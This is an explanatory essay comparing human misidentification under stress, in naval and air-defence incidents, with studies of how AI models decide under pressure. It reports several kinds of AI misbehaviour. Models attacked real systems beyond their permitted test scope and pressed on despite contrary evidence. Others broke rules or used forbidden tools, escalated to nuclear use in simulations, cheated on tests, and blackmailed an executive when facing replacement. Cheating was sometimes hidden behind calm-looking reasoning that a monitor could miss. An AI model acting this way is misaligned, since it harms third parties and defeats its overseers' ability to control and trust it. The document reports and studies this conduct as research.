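The research that Congress funded after the Vincennes became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a programme the US Navy ran through the 1990s. Its researchers put teams of officers through simulated air-defence problems in which some aircraft and orders were ambiguous.

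One product was a display that addressed the failure aboard the Vincennes. It plotted each aircraft's height against its distance over time, so a climb appeared as a rising line and nobody had to compare numbers from memory. It also listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions behind each interpretation. Experienced command teams who tried it needed to ask fewer questions to understand what was happening.

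Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and had leaders give regular short summaries of the situation. In 1999 they reported that these teams performed better than before the training and better than a comparison group. Stress training teaches people what stress does to them and then has them practise under gradually increasing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of it with 1,837 participants in 1996 and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

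These results come from simulator exercises held soon after training, with teams whose equipment worked. A cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes faced a harsher test in December 2024.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December (times are GMT) the carrier's aircraft struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crews expected. At 23:25 the Gettysburg fired a missile at an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to land, and a minute later it fired at a second American F/A-18.

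The first crew watched the missile rise and thought it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected moments before it destroyed their aircraft. The second crew kept flying, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship had also targeted a third American jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The two jets had appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and its crew, who believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, took them for anti-ship missiles. The ship's IFF was not working, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know this. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been failing for weeks and had gone down for about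 three hours that evening. The investigators' explanation, quoted in Air Force Times, was "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

Other sources of information failed at about the same time. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault.

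The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Gettysburg also took no part in planning the strikes, so several of its crew did not know when the jets would leave and return. Entin and Serfaty's method relies on people knowing what their teammates need, which they learn by working together.

The crew had been trained to speak up. The Navy calls this "forceful backup" and expects sailors to challenge a mistaken order and step in if necessary. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake but failed to apply backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with training alone.

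Nobody in charge of the group intervened either. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral, gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report. An order would have had to arrive within about a minute to prevent the shot at the second jet, but the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped it. The ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire on the radio circuits.

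The investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (The War Zone quotes the phrase as "neither responsible nor prudent".) The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025.

That verdict is harsher than the one on Captain Rogers, though Hodges arguably had a stronger reason to fire. Houthi missiles were a regular danger, and counting only deaths, a captain who fears losing 37 sailors should fire if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the contact is a missile and not a jet with two people aboard. With a threshold that low, the jets are safe only if the ship can identify them reliably. The investigators said Hodges could have known his identification systems were faulty and allowed for it. Vice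 Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, accepted part of the blame and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group.

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists poor joint training, backup and cohesion as contributing causes but does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16. Yet the Navy found the IFF fault on other ships across the fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat systems. It also began 15 training initiatives. The Gettysburg's crew were not alone in misidentifying an ally. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone in the same sea, and the drone survived because both missiles failed.

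### Whether the lessons last

The Truman's collision with a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025 raises the same doubt about training. Investigators compared it with two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 American sailors, after which the Navy promised to deal with poor training and overwork. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled and a senior official could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong.

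In the year to September 2026, the US Navy had 16 aviation accidents and 11 accidents at sea in its most serious class, the highest numbers in ten years (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). These figures do not show that crews became more careless, because they are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew and sailed, and it was fighting a war against Iran for much of that year.

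The same war has produced further cases of mistaken identity. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary American assessment (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Investigators have yet to explain in the full investigation how it happened.

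## Have automated systems made the same mistakes?

Mistaken identity also happens when a computer does most of the identifying. Software does not get tired or frightened, but people still set its rules and decide how much to rely on it. Useful questions about each system are what it inferred, what evidence contradicted it, and who could have stopped it in the time available.

| Case | What the system inferred | Contrary evidence | Who could have stopped it | Time available |
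|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile was attacking the battery | The aircraft was on the published route home | The battery's crew | About a minute |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | An Iraqi ballistic missile was coming | No missile existed | Staff at the air-defence headquarters | Unclear, but short |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The nose was too high | A second sensor | The pilots | About eight minutes on the first flight |
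| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Five American missiles were in flight | A real attack would have been far larger | The duty officer, then his superiors | A few minutes |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Real computer systems were simulated | Repeated signs of the real internet | Nobody was watching | Many hours |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Reportedly, the site was a valid target | Reportedly, more recent information | Whoever approved the strike | Unknown |

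### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computer track and classify targets. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which included the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Its transponder had a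 fault, probably a failed power supply, that the crew did not know about.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence, and their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American summary, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry also counted that fault, but its longer list of causes is more convincing, because transponders fail often enough that an air-defence system should allow for it.

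Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before the system could fire. On 2 April the precaution failed, and a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to the official findings, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, and seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Everyone became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the headquarters ordered a launch.

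*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes that order differently. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The officer in charge told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then searched for a target and found the F/A-18. Hawley's version explains how an aircraft could be mistaken for a much faster missile, which the official summary does not, though he published it nearly 14 years later. In the official version, people treated two reports from the same type of system as independent confirmation, a correlated error much like the repeated reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending.

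The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the huge number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully or probably so. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of the 11 targets the batteries fired at. When harmless aircraft outnumber missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. The same arithmetic applies to human operators, and in a third incident an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

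The board wanted operators to have more control, but ballistic missiles can arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an engagement. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, which Hawley says effectively took them out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". *Machine Failing* (2024) groups the Patriot and Vincennes cases together as failures in how the military acquires software,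 which fits Hawley's complaint that developers settle the requirements early and learn too little from users.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. MCAS took that angle from one of the two sensors that measured it.

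*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, describes the two crashes that followed. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people aboard died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right. The crash killed 157 people.

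An airliner climbing normally cannot have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, so even a crude plausibility check would have rejected the reading. MCAS made no such check and did not compare the sensors. Human operators can misread contrary evidence, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, but MCAS never received any. The Indonesian inquiry into the first crash listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

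Boeing relied on the pilots to recognise the fault and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that MCAS used. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing, following official guidance, expected them to respond within three seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the failed sensor. In the real flights, the failed sensor also set off a false stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

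A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They tried several things, turned off the motor and landed safely, so the fault was survivable, but recognising it took much more than three seconds. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, and the Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor. The nose was still heavy, though, and they seem to have switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

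Boeing (2019) later described a redesign in which MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once, and lets the pilots override it. Like the changes to the RBMK reactor, the redesign protects a crew that misunderstands what is happening.

### The satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass such warnings to his superiors, who might have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

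Soviet forces had shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 three weeks earlier. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* notes that the Soviet Union was on alert because it feared retaliation, so the alarm fitted what the leadership expected.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. A first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new, and he knew it had weaknesses. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles would not have come within their range for several more minutes. The first reason was the strongest, because a report of only five missiles was much more likely to come from a faulty system than from a real attack. Petrov said he had been only about half sure that the warning was false. Even so, waiting was sensible, because the radars would soon have shown whether it was real.

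Nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have seen the same empty radar screens. The story also depends largely on what he said years later. He had trained as an engineer, and he believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the human safeguard worked that night because he was the one on shift.

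### AI models and real targets

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which the company's Claude AI models harmed real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests had fictional targets, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

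The models write out their reasoning before each action, and investigators can read it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In its reasoning, it labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet about 1 per cent of the time. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent of it to be probably real.

This resembles scenario fulfilment, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had not read the instructions and the test designers' statement that there was no internet was also evidence. The model's response to new evidence is more telling. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead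 about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real always stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated substitute in 22 per cent of replays.

Its earlier actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the assigned targets stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when given three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It looks like escalation of commitment, though nobody knows whether the mechanism has anything in common with people's reluctance to waste past effort.

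In one replay, researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. If harming a stranger's system is 100 times worse than failing a test, the model should have continued only if it was more than 100/101, or about 99 per cent, sure that the target was simulated. Its first answer implied that it was 95 per cent sure, so it should have stopped.

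The other models made different mistakes:

- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.
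- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its task had become impossible and tried to give up. The command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended.

The test's design contributed a good deal to the outcome in the last case. When the instructions gave the research model a way to abandon the task without a penalty, it did so in every replay that started from the point where its original target shut down.

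No person took part in the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a later search of its records, and the fourth, from January, only in August. It has since added monitoring that it says would reliably block such behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The adviser beside Captain Rogers made a similar mistake when he accepted his colleagues' reports without looking at his own screen.

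In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic often used AI models to classify the evidence. The company is investigating its own product, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, is conducting a separate investigation.

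### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

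The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an internal review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not published a finding that blames AI.

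The military began an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the findings were still unpublished, which left the role of AI unresolved.

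David Petraeus, a retired American general, said the same day that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human also made the final decision aboard the Vincennes. Nobody outside the inquiry knows how much the person could check, which is the important question.

Old data can mislead people even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence staff had misidentified the building, and databases still listed the embassy at its former address. If the reports about Minab are correct, AI did not create the error in the data, but it may have made it easier to approve a target without looking for newer information.

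### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, although the gauges contradicted them.

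Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that every professional pilot who received a false engine-fire message in a simulator shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The study was small, but it suggests that people can unknowingly invent evidence for a machine's message, as some of the Vincennes crew may have done for what a colleague told them.

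Automation can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Hawley writes that operators who mostly monitor a system are slower to notice trouble and to take control, and gradually lose proficiency. A general asked him how to maintain vigilance through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this is often unreasonable to expect of people. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In a briefing on the 2003 shootdowns, the Army said that Patriot officers' skills in keeping track of all aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, so automation was not the only reason.

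The usual example of lost skill is Air France flight 447, which hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, and the pilots could probably have kept the aircraft safe by holding its attitude and engine power steady. The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. Other crews kept control in similar incidents that the investigators studied, so the loss of the autopilot does not by itself explain the crash.

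Their mistake was almost the opposite of automation bias, because the stall warning was correct and they did not act on it. The stall warnings on the two 737 MAX flights were false, so telling pilots to trust their warnings more would have helped in the first case but done harm on the MAX flights. Hawley argues that crews must learn when to trust a system through experience that includes difficult cases. He adds that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to step in.

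## How do AI models decide in simulated crises and under pressure?

Researchers can test how pressure affects the choices of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write a dilemma, add a sentence that raises the pressure, and count what a model chooses over many runs. This comes close to experiments that nobody can run, such as replaying the Iran Air shootdown with a different crew, or giving the 2026 hacking tests to a human team to see whether people would have stopped sooner. Few researchers give people the same dilemmas, so it is often hard to tell whether a result is peculiar to machines.

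### Breaking a rule at work

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compared how people and AI models decide under pressure. An AI model drafted 200 office situations in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal, and people checked them. In one, a large customer will leave unless the company builds a feature that its rules forbid. The study presented each situation on its own and with each of five kinds of pressure: a strategic benefit from breaking the rule, a risk from following it, an appeal to loyalty or fairness, an instruction from a senior person, and a personal reward. Seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, and seven models did the same task. They could follow the rule, break it or defer to a superior, which the paper calls "escalating".

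Without added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8 per cent of the time and broke it 10.9 per cent. Under pressure, they followed it 42 to 52 per cent of the time. They broke it most often, 33.4 per cent of the time, when someone senior wanted them to.

The models differed widely even without added pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss followed the rule about as often as people did. Three small models, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, broke it 68 to 76 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini deferred in 79.8 per cent of cases. Pressure raised GPT-5's rate of deferring from 31.3 per cent to between 54 and 72 per cent.

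The personal reward produced the clearest difference between people and models. It roughly doubled the rate at which people broke the rule, to 20.1 per cent, but GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6 to 4.0 per cent of cases. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from serving themselves. The bonus was imaginary for the human volunteers too, so the lack of a real payment does not explain the difference.

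The study does not measure who decided better. People agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), so most scenarios had no accepted right answer. The value of deferring also depends on the judgment of the person who receives the question. When the Vincennes consulted its headquarters, nobody there corrected the false F-14 report.

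### Failing investments and risky bets

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment. They adapted a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which business students invested in one division of a company, learned how it had done, and then divided more money between two divisions. The students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

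When the model had a further $20 million to invest, it put an average of $4.65 million into a failing division that it had chosen itself, less than the $5.18 million it put into one that a predecessor had chosen. Successful divisions got about $14 million. In 500 trials as a consultant, the model never backed an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division.

Two other set-ups gave very different results. In one, two copies of the model discussed the investment for three rounds. They put more into the failing division in 46.2 per cent of trials when one copy had the final say, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as equals. These figures need caution because the published averages are inconsistent. If two groups of equal size gave one division 46 and 99 per cent of the money, the overall average cannot be 49 per cent.

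In the other set-up, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was getting divorced and paying for a child's college. On average, the model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version without the personal story or compare the model with people. An executive whose own money depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may simply have played the character well.

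*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, and the models usually scored higher. In one task, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on which colour hid a coin. The models almost always picked the more common colour. People chose it less consistently, especially when the split was six to four. However, they bet only about a quarter of their points at those odds and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models adjusted their bets much less, and two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds.

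Betting heavily earned the highest scores, because a bet on the more common colour raises the score on average. The same habit would be dangerous with irreversible decisions, where the decision to act can depend on whether confidence is 60 or 90 per cent.

### Simulated international crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to models and to national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

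Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

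Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict AI models in national security work were premature, but ten runs per setting of one small model cannot support that conclusion. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so nobody knows whether restraint made those goals harder to achieve.

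In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much stronger models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, with values up to 1,000 that the players could not see.

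In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic attack. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for most of 18 turns, and Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the 19th. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and one of the random accidents in Payne's game turned them into all-out war.

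Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the effects of the two cannot be fully separated. The fixed end also changed the incentives, because a side about to lose on the last turn gains nothing by holding back unless it cares about something other than winning. Human leaders do care about other things, but no people played the game for comparison. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that has restrained people since 1945, or that 80 years is too short a record to show how strong human restraint is.

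### One model, three different answers

Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 in different ways. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about crises that might turn nuclear. The models chose from five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians.

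| Study | The task | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Recommend one of five options to a named country | Under 2% of answers (true of all eight models) |
| Payne, February 2026 | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent, August 2026 | Choose the last move of a game against a defenceless rival | 93–100%, depending on the scenario and language |

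These results are compatible because the tasks rewarded different things. They show that a single figure for how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons means little without the prompt that produced it.

Small changes to a prompt could also change how often a model launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs when its side was already winning, and never in Japanese. When he added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When he kept the English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had left out. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in nearly every run in every language.

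Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some runs but not others. Telling the model that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. Changing the country had a bigger effect, with an average rate of 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in policy, and the researchers had no human answers to compare it with.

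### Deadlines, scarce resources and rising targets

A written deadline gives a model a reason to act differently, but it does not reduce the time the model has to think unless researchers also limit how much it can write. For people, a deadline also reduces the time for checking, so a model that breaks rules under a written deadline is not making the same mistake as a hurried operator.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that they could complete with a safe tool or a forbidden one, and warned them of the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always failed. Messages then put growing pressure on the model, for example over deadlines, scarce resources or money. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent for using the forbidden tool. The score for o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding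 name but left the warnings unchanged.

These scores probably exaggerate how readily a model breaks rules at any one moment. Using the forbidden tool once ended the run, so a model with a constant 12 per cent chance of using it at each of twelve messages would do so in 78 per cent of runs. The pressure grew while the safe tool kept failing, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of pressure from that of repeated failure. Real operators often face both at once, as the KLM crew did when delays and fog built up together.

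Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that models broke more of their instructions on a travel-planning task when it took more than fifty steps or when the software tools were unreliable, though nobody had urged them to hurry. In other tests, they gave models a request that the rules made impossible, such as meeting a deadline that required a flight when the policy banned flying, so the right response was to refuse. Jiang and Tang report that models with stronger reasoning gave up their safety rules faster because they were better at justifying doing so.

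*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026) tested models as business decision-makers and found that every one broke some rules. In simulations of 30 periods with rising performance targets, some models followed a rule at first and later broke it, while others never broke it. A short test would have missed these later failures. As of that study, the problem had persisted through several generations of models.

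### First guesses and shared mistakes

AI models make an error much like premature closure in long conversations. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the information came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early and then kept relying on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong. Facts also emerge gradually in emergencies, but these were ordinary tasks such as writing code, with no lives at stake.

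Asking several models can reduce errors, but only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they always make the same errors.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate across more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

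Nobody seems to have measured whether AI models make the same errors in simulated crises. The nearest evidence is from Jensen and colleagues, who found that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their answers about escalating a crisis. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly all the answers were against it. These scenarios have no right answers, so that agreement can't be counted as a shared error.

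Asking a model the same question several times reveals its uncertainty only if its answers differ. In simulated crises, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's answers choosing nuclear use were to questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so asking again would have revealed its uncertainty. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the same crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

### Does anything in a model act like stress?

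Jiang and Tang say that the pressure they study is a property of the situation and "does not correspond to an internal psychological state of the model". Research at Anthropic complicates this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a pattern of activity for each emotion.

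The patterns appeared in other texts where the emotion would fit, even if nobody named it. In one programming task with tests that no honest solution could pass, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed, then weakened after the model found a trick that passed the tests.

The researchers then artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns in a similar programming task and in a scenario where the model plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair.

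| Change to the model | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The "desperate" pattern inside the model is perhaps the closest thing to stress found in an AI model so far. It strengthens when a task looks impossible, and strengthening it artificially makes the model cut corners. The model's written reasoning did not always reveal the change. In one example where the pattern was strengthened, the model cheated while its text read as calm and methodical, so a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning could miss the change.

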